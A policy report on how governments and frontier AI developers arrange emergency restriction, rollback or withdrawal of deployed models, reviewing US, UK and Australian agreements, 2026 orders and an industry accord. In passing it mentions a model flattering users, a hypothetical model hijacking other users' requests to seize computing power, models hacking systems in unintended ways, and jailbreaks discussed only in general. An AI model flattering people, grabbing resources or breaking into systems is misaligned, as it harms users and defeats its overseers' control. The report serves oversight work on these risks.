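# Pre-arranged emergency cooperation between governments and frontier AI developers

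## What an emergency request involves

Emergency cooperation between governments and frontier AI developers consists of the contacts, procedures and duties through which a government can ask a company to limit, reverse or end access to an AI model already in use. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train and offer the most capable general-purpose models. In a standing arrangement, both sides settle these matters before an emergency so that they don't have to find contacts or argue about authority during one.

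The idea is only a few years old. In a US Senate hearing in 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Senator Richard Blumenthal discussed ways to recall dangerous AI models from the market. Soon afterwards, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out a procedure developers could follow in *Deployment Corrections*, having found very little public work on what to do after release. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Such requests now occur in practice. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to cut off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government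 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

### Hosted models and published weights

A frontier AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. To produce an answer, a computer loads the weights and runs the user's text through them. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and the user's phone or program only sends and receives text. For example, customers used Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's app, coding tool and developer platform, and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but none of them held a copy of the weights.

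A developer that hosts its model can change or stop it centrally. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor use, cap the number of requests, revoke accounts, update safeguards and discontinue the model altogether. A change on the servers reaches every user, whether or not they want it. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that partner companies may also hold the weights and that providers of computing power have some leverage of their own, so a request may have to reach several firms. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that when access to the model returned, Anthropic reopened its own products first and promised that the three cloud services would follow as quickly as possible.

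Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which lets people run a model privately, adapt it to neglected languages and audit it independently. However, none of the measures on that list work on a downloaded copy. Its holder can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms, connect it to other software and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) there is no way to roll back all existing copies, and a determined person can still find one. A government can therefore ask the publisher to do very little beyond removing the download page and closing any service the publisher hosts. O'Brien and colleagues left such models out of their procedure for this reason.

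The distinction between hosted and downloadable models matters more as their capabilities converge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best closed models lead the best open ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. If that is right, withdrawing a hosted model will in some cases help only for the months until a downloadable model can do the same thing. Theft or a leak can also suddenly make a hosted model publicly available.

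### Restriction, rollback and withdrawal

A restriction limits who can use a model or what they can use it for. In January 2026, after several governments put pressure on Elon Musk's company xAI over sexualised images of real people, the company limited image creation and editing in its Grok chatbot to paying subscribers. It also stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and blocked users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes all three measures.

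A rollback returns users to an earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsiveness. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, as a quick partial remedy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. Although no outside party had to persuade the company to act, this took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

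A withdrawal ends all access to a model. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model that invented facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues cite both cases but caution that neither model had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that runs inside customer software can break that software, and in some industries the interruption could lead to deaths.

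Nvidia's published safety framework includes reducing access to a model, going back to a previous version, and discontinuing the model as parts of the company's own response to misuse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces the passage. In this report, a withdrawal request is a government's request for any of these three measures.

A narrower measure can be harder to carry out than a broader one. A restriction requires the developer to tell users apart. That is fairly simple with paying customers but much harder with people who use another company's app built on the model, because the developer may see their requests only as traffic from that company.

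### From detection to restored access

O'Brien and colleagues borrowed their procedure from computer security and wrote it for developers. It has four stages (preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery), much like the four phases in China's Emergency Response Law. When a government is also involved, the work has eight steps.

First, someone detects a problem, who may be on the developer's monitoring team, a government tester, a competitor or a journalist. Testing before release will miss some dangers, and others only arise later, when users connect the model to new tools or the developer updates it.

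The finder then has to reach someone who can act, which can be difficult. When Amazon had concerns about Fable 5, it went to the US Treasury Secretary, who happened to know the related Mythos model because large banks planned to use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. A standing arrangement would provide a duty officer on each side, so that reaching the right person would not depend on luck.

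The developer next needs to verify who is asking. Anyone can claim to speak for a ministry, and a successful false request would itself be an attack, since it would cut off all the model's customers at once. If the two sides have exchanged phone numbers or cryptographic keys beforehand, the developer can call back and confirm the requester's identity in minutes. It also needs to know whether the agency has the authority to make the request.

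The agency then shows its evidence. Some requests concern a jailbreak, which is a method of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. The useful evidence in that case is the exact prompt and the model's output, because the developer can test it. The agency may hesitate to share this if it came from a secret source, and both sides need a secure channel because anyone who intercepts a working jailbreak could use it. They may still disagree about how serious the jailbreak is. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and proposed scoring each one by how much capability it unlocks, across how many tasks, how easily an attacker can use it and how easy it is to find.

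The developer then has to decide, and someone available at that hour needs the authority to do so. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a model begins to hijack other users' requests between one and two in the morning to gain computing power. An automatic limit closes access for everyone except a small set of essential customers, and by five o'clock the security team has concluded that a hack is under way. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, but the plan gives the team leader the authority to shut the model down. After consulting it, the team leader does so without having to wake the chief executive.

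Engineers cut access, and customers who cannot do without the service switch to a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. A developer that has guaranteed a minimum uptime pays for every hour offline, so O'Brien and colleagues advise writing emergency exceptions into contracts in advance.

Someone must also confirm that access has been cut by trying the model through each app, interface and cloud service. In the invented case, the automatic limit did not fix the fault. The essential customers who kept their access still received answers unrelated to their questions about 15 percent of the time, so a developer that had reported success after that first measure would have been wrong.

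Finally, the developer repairs the model, tests it, ideally with outside parties, and restores access. Drafters who focus on shutting models off can easily overlook whose approval is needed to restore access. O'Brien and colleagues cite a pause in AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine trials, after which the company needed approval from regulators in Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and the United Kingdom to continue one of the trials. The developer of a model sold worldwide could likewise need approval from regulators in several countries.

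### Measuring the time

Three measures describe how quickly the parties act in an emergency. Notification time runs from the event until the other party learns of it. Compliance time runs from the request until access ends. Restoration time runs from when access ends until it returns.

| Clock time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 09:10 | A government tester finds a jailbreak that makes a hosted model write working attack code |
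| Tuesday, 11:40 | The tester's agency reaches the developer's duty officer, who verifies the call |
| Tuesday, 12:30 | After showing the evidence, the agency asks the developer to withdraw the model |
| Tuesday, 14:00 | The developer closes its own app and programming interface |
| Tuesday, 16:30 | The last cloud partner cuts access, and the agency confirms it |
| Friday, 10:30 | Access returns with a new safeguard |

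Notification took two and a half hours, compliance four hours and restoration 66 hours. The model stayed available for seven hours and twenty minutes between discovery and the complete cut, fifty minutes longer than notification and compliance combined. The two sides spent those fifty minutes discussing the evidence before anyone made a request. Neither measure includes that discussion, so both would be the same however long it lasted. The starting point is also open to dispute. If attackers had been using the jailbreak since Sunday, the time from first misuse to notification would be about two days.

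Developers also notify governments, and most of the deadlines lawmakers have set are for these reports. Zhang and colleagues list several. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. These deadlines cover only reporting, so a developer could meet all of them while the model keeps running.

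### From informal request to legal order

In the least binding kind of request, an official asks and the company may refuse. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI in mid-2026 to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. How free a company is to refuse depends on what the official could do next. Demir (2026), in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*, cites an unnamed Axios source who said that in June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act or face federal licensing restrictions.

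The memorandum of understanding is the middle option. It is a signed document that records what each side intends to do, but it is usually not enforceable in court. It can still settle the contacts, the secure channel and the rules of confidentiality, and a company that ignores it loses goodwill. Government programmes can also be non-binding without a signed document. The US executive order of June 2026 set up a 30-day review window in which developers may show their most cyber-capable models to national security agencies, but it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

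The most binding requests are orders that officials give under a statute, with penalties for refusal. California's government has proposed a power of this kind. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could halt a model at once on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control of it. The developer would have to obey first and could then ask a court for an injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The legislature has not adopted the proposal, and the state currently has no such power.

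A binding arrangement can be slow. An agency may need days to draft an order that survives a court challenge, while a call between two people who trust each other might end access within the hour, or achieve nothing. Every standing arrangement therefore needs to be judged separately on what binds the developer and how many hours it takes.

The texts of agreements, pledges and statutes show what a developer has promised or must do, but usually say little about how quickly it could act. The real cases of 2026 show how many hours responses took, but there are few of them, and much of the detail comes from the companies involved or from unnamed sources. Police requests for user data and the emergency duties of telephone companies have a much longer history, though handing over one customer's records is a smaller step than switching off a product that other businesses depend on. Joint exercises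 can show whether the contacts work, but not whether a company would give up revenue in a real emergency, because an exercise doesn't require it to.

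## Agreements between developers and government AI institutes

The written agreements closest to a standing arrangement are between frontier developers and the government institutes that test their models. The US institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Britain's equivalent is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Both institutes study what models can do and how well their safeguards hold, but neither is a regulator. Their agreements are best known for testing before release, whereas a withdrawal request concerns a model that customers already use.

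### The US agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies planned joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. NIST did not mention requests to restrict or withdraw models.

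CAISI reached new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quoted a spokesperson as saying that these partnerships are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). NIST did not explain which terms had changed. The companies may have been anticipating stricter rules, since the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering advance clearance of new models.

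Under the agreements, CAISI can evaluate models both before public release and after deployment. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see the model's full capabilities. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they send regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. In an emergency, developers whose staff already work in such environments may be able to see evidence that an agency would not send through ordinary channels.

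By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. The total is good evidence of a working relationship between CAISI and the companies, but NIST did not break it down by developer or by whether the model had already been released. It also does not show whether any company limited a model as a result of an evaluation.

No text of a US agreement appears to be public, and the announcements leave basic matters open. NIST wrote that the agreements "enable" post-deployment assessment, which could mean either that CAISI can insist on it or that a company permits it case by case. The difference matters less for the public version of a hosted model, which CAISI could test as any customer can, than for the version without safeguards and the developer's records of how people are using the model, which customers never see.

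Outsiders also cannot know how long the agreements last, how either side can end them, whether a developer must tell CAISI about an incident, or what confidentiality rules apply. If CAISI may pass findings to an agency with legal powers, a routine test could lead to an order, and a company would want to know that before handing over a model. The agreements probably do not require developers to withdraw a model, since NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements", but they could still include a clause on emergency contacts or rollback.

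Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes work with CAISI on adversarial assessments, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour, ways to misuse a system and ways it can fail. Microsoft and CAISI will build shared datasets and procedures so that others can repeat the tests. The announcement does not mention emergencies, but a company announcement is not a full list of terms. The White House also has a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which it finalised in August 2026 but had still not released in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

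### The British and Australian texts

Britain publishes its memoranda with individual developers, so readers can check them clause by clause. The earliest, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), dates from February 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July, and DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) in December. Australia signed a comparable document with Anthropic on 1 April 2026, which the Australian Government (2026) published in full. The table compares these four with what NIST has announced about the US agreements.

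| Agreement | Legal effect | Contacts | Duration and termination | Information sharing | Restriction or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US with five developers, 2024–2026 | Text unpublished | CAISI as "primary point of contact" | Text unpublished | Assessment before and after release, feedback to developers | Text unpublished |
| UK–Anthropic, February 2025 | "voluntary, not legally binding" | None | None | Continued research with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks | None |
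| UK–OpenAI, July 2025 | "voluntary, not legally binding" | None | None | Possible "technical information sharing programme" | None |
| UK–Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "voluntary, not legally binding" | Postal addresses of the two parties | 36 months, no clause on early exit | "enhanced technical information exchange", priority access to models | None |
| Australia–Anthropic, April 2026 | "not intended to have legal effect" | None | None | "Technical exchanges" with safety institutions | None |

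The UK government's memoranda with OpenAI and Google DeepMind are mostly about economic growth and public services. The OpenAI memorandum covers data centres and tools for civil servants, and the Google DeepMind one includes a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. Each has only a paragraph or two on security.

All three British texts are also "without prejudice" to binding agreements, so they leave any contract between the parties unchanged and give neither side new power over the other. Britain could still pass a law on withdrawal, and the developer could not cite the memorandum as a defence. Each text also keeps the partnership separate from government purchasing. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, for example, taking part neither helps nor harms the company when it competes for future contracts. The documents therefore give ministers no commercial means of getting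 a model taken offline either.

The lack of termination clauses matters more in practice than in law, because the memoranda are not binding and either party can stop cooperating at any time. A notice period, even an unenforceable one, would set an expectation that a company keeps responding to the government for some weeks after a dispute. Without one, cooperation could end on the day of the dispute, which might well fall during an emergency.

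The contact details are even less detailed. The Google DeepMind memorandum gives street addresses for DSIT in Whitehall and Google in Mountain View, but no telephone number or responsible official. Ministers and chief executives signed for the two sides, and people in those posts change. Peter Kyle signed the Anthropic memorandum for Britain in February 2025, and by December Liz Kendall held his post.

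The provisions on information sharing vary in firmness. Anthropic and DSIT "will continue" their research collaboration through UK AISI. OpenAI and the government "will collaborate" on understanding and reducing security risks, but the specifics are all in a list of what this "may include". The Google DeepMind agreement goes furthest. It provides for UK AISI to have priority technical access to the company's frontier models, and for an exchange of information on signs of accelerating progress, economic effects and emerging security risks. It doesn't define "priority" or distinguish between models before and after release. It also includes a plan to explore AI tools that find and repair threats to national cyber resilience, but this concerns attacks on British systems, so a fault in Google's own model would fall under the exchange of information on security risks, if anywhere.

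Britain is only somewhat more open than the United States, because the published memoranda refer to older or more detailed arrangements between UK AISI and the same companies. The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes, but does not reproduce, a separate research memorandum covering shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring a model's written reasoning. Microsoft's 2026 agreement with UK AISI, on testing dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, is also known from the company's description. An emergency clause could exist in one of these documents, although nothing in the descriptions suggests one.

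In Australia, the information would at first have had no obvious recipient. The memorandum provides for technical exchanges with bodies that include Australia's AI Safety Institute, but the government was still setting up that institute eight weeks after the signing, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The overview describes a separate agreement under which Australia and Britain plan to share information on emerging capabilities and risks, so Australia might receive a warning about a model from Britain sooner than from the developer.

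### From testing to withdrawal

A government can ask a company to withdraw a model without anyone's permission. People who speak of a right to request withdrawal want the developer to promise who will answer, how soon they will decide and what evidence will count. A testing agreement contains none of these promises. It provides evidence, which is sometimes not quite the kind needed.

Suppose a government tester finds that a model with its safeguards removed can plan an attack on a water utility. This is a good reason to study the safeguards, but it doesn't show that the public can get the same help, since customers use the protected version. To support a withdrawal request, the tester would also need a jailbreak that works on the deployed model. Under the existing agreements, she can pass the jailbreak to the developer's researchers, who may patch it that afternoon or put it in a queue. If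 the company decides that the jailbreak is too minor to act on, the published texts don't describe a next step, and she would have to find a different agency with a legal power and explain the matter again.

The existing channel works for repairs. NIST (2025) reported that CAISI, working with UK AISI, identified security issues in OpenAI's and Anthropic's advanced systems, and that both companies then described concrete improvements they had made. This is probably the best public evidence that the agreements change products, but it is limited evidence about whether a company would withdraw a model. Fixing a flaw gives a company a better product to sell, so its interests match the government's, whereas switching off a model loses it revenue and breaks its customers' software, perhaps over a danger it considers exaggerated.

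The US government has not relied on the agreements alone. In June 2026, after government testing, an order took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. A month earlier, a spokesperson had described Anthropic's partnership with CAISI as ongoing.

Drafters could narrow the gap without making anything binding. The Google DeepMind memorandum already has terms on data protection and conflicts of interest, so a clause with two duty phone numbers and a target response time would fit. The Australian text expressly allows the parties to make separate arrangements for particular areas. Such a clause would commit a company only to answering. The company could still refuse the request, but the government would know within hours that it had to find another way.

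### CAISI as the point of contact

At the direction of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, CAISI serves as industry's "primary point of contact" within the US government. NIST listed the subjects as testing, collaborative research and best practice, but not emergencies. A developer with an urgent problem might well call CAISI first, because the developer's researchers know the people there. But the designation includes no instruction for other companies or agencies to do the same, and in June Amazon took its concerns about Fable 5 to the Treasury Secretary.

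The institute's leadership has also changed repeatedly. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the director's job after four days in the spring of 2026, according to Axios. His successor, Chris Fall, was director when NIST announced the May agreements but resigned within months. The head of NIST has since doubled as acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By October the institute had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, which makes it hard to staff an emergency desk around the clock while also testing models from five companies.

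It is now unclear who gives the centre its instructions. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months before that, around April. If that is right, the White House was already involved in CAISI when NIST presented it as industry's main contact. These accounts rest on unnamed officials, and Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce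 Department for comment.

The move has an advantage in an emergency, because a tester who reports to the National Cyber Director is closer to someone who can bring in other agencies than a tester inside a standards body. But a developer that gets a call from CAISI has to judge whether it is hearing a technical finding or a political instruction. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. Such suspicion would slow compliance when the evidence is hard to share.

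### The case for voluntary access and its critics

The institutes' strongest argument for voluntary access is that it lets them test models early. CAISI has examined leading models that the public has never seen, often in versions without safeguards. Handing over such a model is risky for a developer, which would probably be more reluctant if the recipient could use the results to take the product off the market. Companies also benefit from the institutes' expertise. Microsoft wrote that testing for national security risks depends on expertise that only CAISI, UK AISI and the agencies they work with have, and by August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give CAISI more money. Early access also helps in an emergency, because a tester who has already spent weeks with a model will recognise a serious jailbreak faster than an official who is new to it.

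Critics respond that the companies can take back whatever they have given. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* objects that the British memorandum with OpenAI binds neither the company nor the government. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* applies a stricter test to the White House accord of September 2026, a separate pledge by six companies. The test comes from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can attach conditions to foreign investments on national security grounds. By law, those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The article, written by someone who has negotiated such conditions, objects to the accord's verbs "believe" and "should". The published memoranda would fail the test too. Some of their verbs are firmer, but the clause on legal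 effect rules out enforcement, and outsiders cannot verify whether UK AISI's access is really a priority.

A second complaint concerns secrecy. The Associated Press contrasts CAISI, which has stopped publishing its research, with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars, publishes the data and sets standards that manufacturers must meet. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, argues that officials should explain such consequential decisions publicly. Some secrecy is defensible, since publishing a jailbreak would help attackers. The case for keeping the terms of the agreements secret seems weaker, since Britain and Australia have published theirs without apparent harm.

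Trust may also be weaker than the institutes' argument assumes. In March 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a security risk, and federal judges backed the decision the next month, although the company was cooperating with CAISI throughout. Nick Patience of the research firm Futurum Group told CIO Dive that the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI were nonetheless a form of "political insurance" for the businesses that buy AI models. Anthropic's experience suggests that this protection is limited, because cooperating with one agency doesn't stop another from acting against a developer. Developers deciding how much to share with the testers therefore have to consider what the rest of the government might do.

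The need for trust is a fair reason to keep the power to order a model's withdrawal away from the people who test it. But it doesn't justify leaving a duty officer and a deadline for replying out of the agreements, because neither would make a company more nervous about handing over its next model.

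## Public commitments and the new federal reporting system

Developers have also made public commitments outside the testing agreements. Since June 2026 the US government has added an executive order, a presidential memorandum, an accord with six companies and a task force that is building a system for reporting AI incidents. None of these commits a developer to act on a withdrawal request. Most cover what a company does before release, or how soon the government learns of problems afterwards.

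### Promises before 2026

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test their models before release and to work towards sharing information with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, which would include jailbreaks. However, the companies named no recipient in government and no deadline, and they would still decide what to do about a model after sharing information about it.

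At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk the company considers intolerable and what it will do if a model reaches that level. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. This is the closest any public promise comes to a promise of withdrawal, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its model has crossed it, and governments have no procedure for challenging that judgment.

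The frameworks differ in when companies would inform governments and how firmly they promise to. In the October 2024 edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's baseline standard. In the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to share information with the authorities if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed a serious public risk that the company had not reduced. Anthropic's promise was firm, but a model's capabilities triggered it, so the notice would normally come before release. Google DeepMind's clause suits an emergency better but was only an aim. Neither company set a deadline. Companies can rewrite these documents when they like, and Anthropic has revised its policy several times, so an official can't assume that last year's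 notification clause still applies.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to design a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company can ask whether a model it is still building is covered, and can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

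JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes this window as the 30 days before public release. Under the order itself, the window closes earlier, when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners, partly so that critical infrastructure operators can strengthen their defences first.

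Trump added that this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had earlier likened the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that decides whether medicines may be sold in the United States. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, complained that companies could still release powerful models. In *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (Forrest, 2026), a lawyer said that companies using AI had nothing to do, while developers now faced some uncertainty about releases.

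That uncertainty comes from the order's text. The disclaimer stops officials from citing this part of the order as a licensing power, and the order gives the government no new means of stopping a release. But another clause preserves every power that agencies already hold by law, and the order doesn't protect developers from those powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Later that month, the White House told OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* called this the clearest sign yet of a licensing regime.

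The order does little about models already on the market. It does not instruct officials to reassess a covered model after release, and it makes nobody responsible for asking for its withdrawal. The testing could still help indirectly, because if the NSA has already measured a model's cyber capabilities, officials who later receive a jailbreak will have a better idea of what it could unlock. But the benchmarks are classified, and officials share the results with developers only "as appropriate". The government and a developer could therefore end up arguing about how serious a jailbreak is when only the government has the test results.

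The order also changed who leads within the government. The Commerce Secretary had already made CAISI the primary point of contact for industry. For covered frontier models, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are in charge, and they consult several offices, including the Commerce Department through NIST. Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The clearinghouse gives developers an obvious place to report a flaw that their model finds in banking software, for example, but they have no such place to report a problem with the model itself.

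### Military dependence and NSPM-11

Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). These agencies rely on computing power and models that private companies built and that the government could not replicate, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains. Trump responded to this dependence by requiring the agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

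A power to withdraw models works only if developers can cut off access to them. If the military uses a hosted model on the same servers as everyone else, a developer that can cut off the public can cut off the military too. Military agencies could avoid this by running a copy of the model on their own machines, but a withdrawal would then leave that copy running with whatever fault had caused the emergency.

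How badly the two aims conflict depends partly on a point of grammar. If the words about knowledge and approval apply only to modifying a system, a company may not hold the power to disable a military system at all, even for use at the government's request. If they apply to the whole list, a company could keep a shutdown control and use it only with the government's consent, which a withdrawal request would normally provide. The second reading makes more sense in an emergency, and agencies could write it into their contracts. They would also have to name the official who can consent, because the Commerce Department might want a model offline while the Navy is using it, and a developer's duty officer can't settle that dispute.

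Less drastic measures raise the same difficulty. Returning a military system to last month's version would probably count as a material modification. Adding a safeguard that refuses some requests might too. When GPT-4o began flattering its users, OpenAI decided on its own to change the model's instructions on a Sunday night. A comparable repair to a military system would have to wait for approval.

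The memorandum also requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Withdrawing a model once in a real emergency would hardly count as repeated action, but a company that regularly withdrew models whenever it had doubts might lose its contracts.

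Since the rule covers only systems that national security personnel depend on, developers can still withdraw the public version of a model. The simplest way to satisfy both aims is to have a public version that the developer can stop and a separate military version that only the government can stop. The developer would then have to tell the agencies about a dangerous fault immediately, because only they could act on it. The published memorandum has no procedure for this. It defines "AI incident response" as covering preparation, detection and recovery, but the term appears nowhere else in the text. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which may contain the procedure.

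The June order against Anthropic showed how one-sided the policy is. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that Washington made the company do to allied governments what NSPM-11 bars any vendor from being able to do to the United States. Many of those allies were already using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in critical systems. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the publication that the memorandum was a "study in conflicting impulses", because agencies want as much commercial AI as possible but fear the limits its makers might build in.

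### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House accord with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Under the accord, an internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator each check that these controls work. An independent committee of the board receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

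All this reporting stays within the company. If an auditor found that a deployed model had been breaking into other firms' computers, she would tell the board committee, which would make sure engineers dealt with it. The company would then have kept its promise without telling any government agency. Fixing the problem could mean withdrawing the model, but the company would choose the remedy.

The companies also set their own standards. They plan to meet regularly to agree on best practices, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord has no common auditor and no single testing method. Two auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same weakness in two companies' models. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding",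 and the signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

The accord could still make an emergency easier to handle. An outside auditor who already knows a company's monitoring systems could quickly confirm that a reported fault is real, which would help if the government and the developer disagreed about the evidence. A board committee with clear responsibility for safety could decide in advance who may switch off a model at night. The accord doesn't mention either measure, but both would be compatible with it.

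The companies and the government have since agreed on dates. CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reports that members of the task force met the signatories on 3 December. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for controls that monitor the alignment of their models, including whether models get into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same day to review compliance.

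An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have one month before the committee's first review. That is probably enough time to describe a company's controls but not to test them thoroughly. The wording is weakest on the committee, which is supposed to oversee the internal team and the auditors. None of the dates applies to notifying the government or restricting a model.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its reporting system

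The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is responsible for making the accord firmer. Its name follows a 29 September executive order that requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents, so it doesn't refer to a new kind of system. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Defense Department. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

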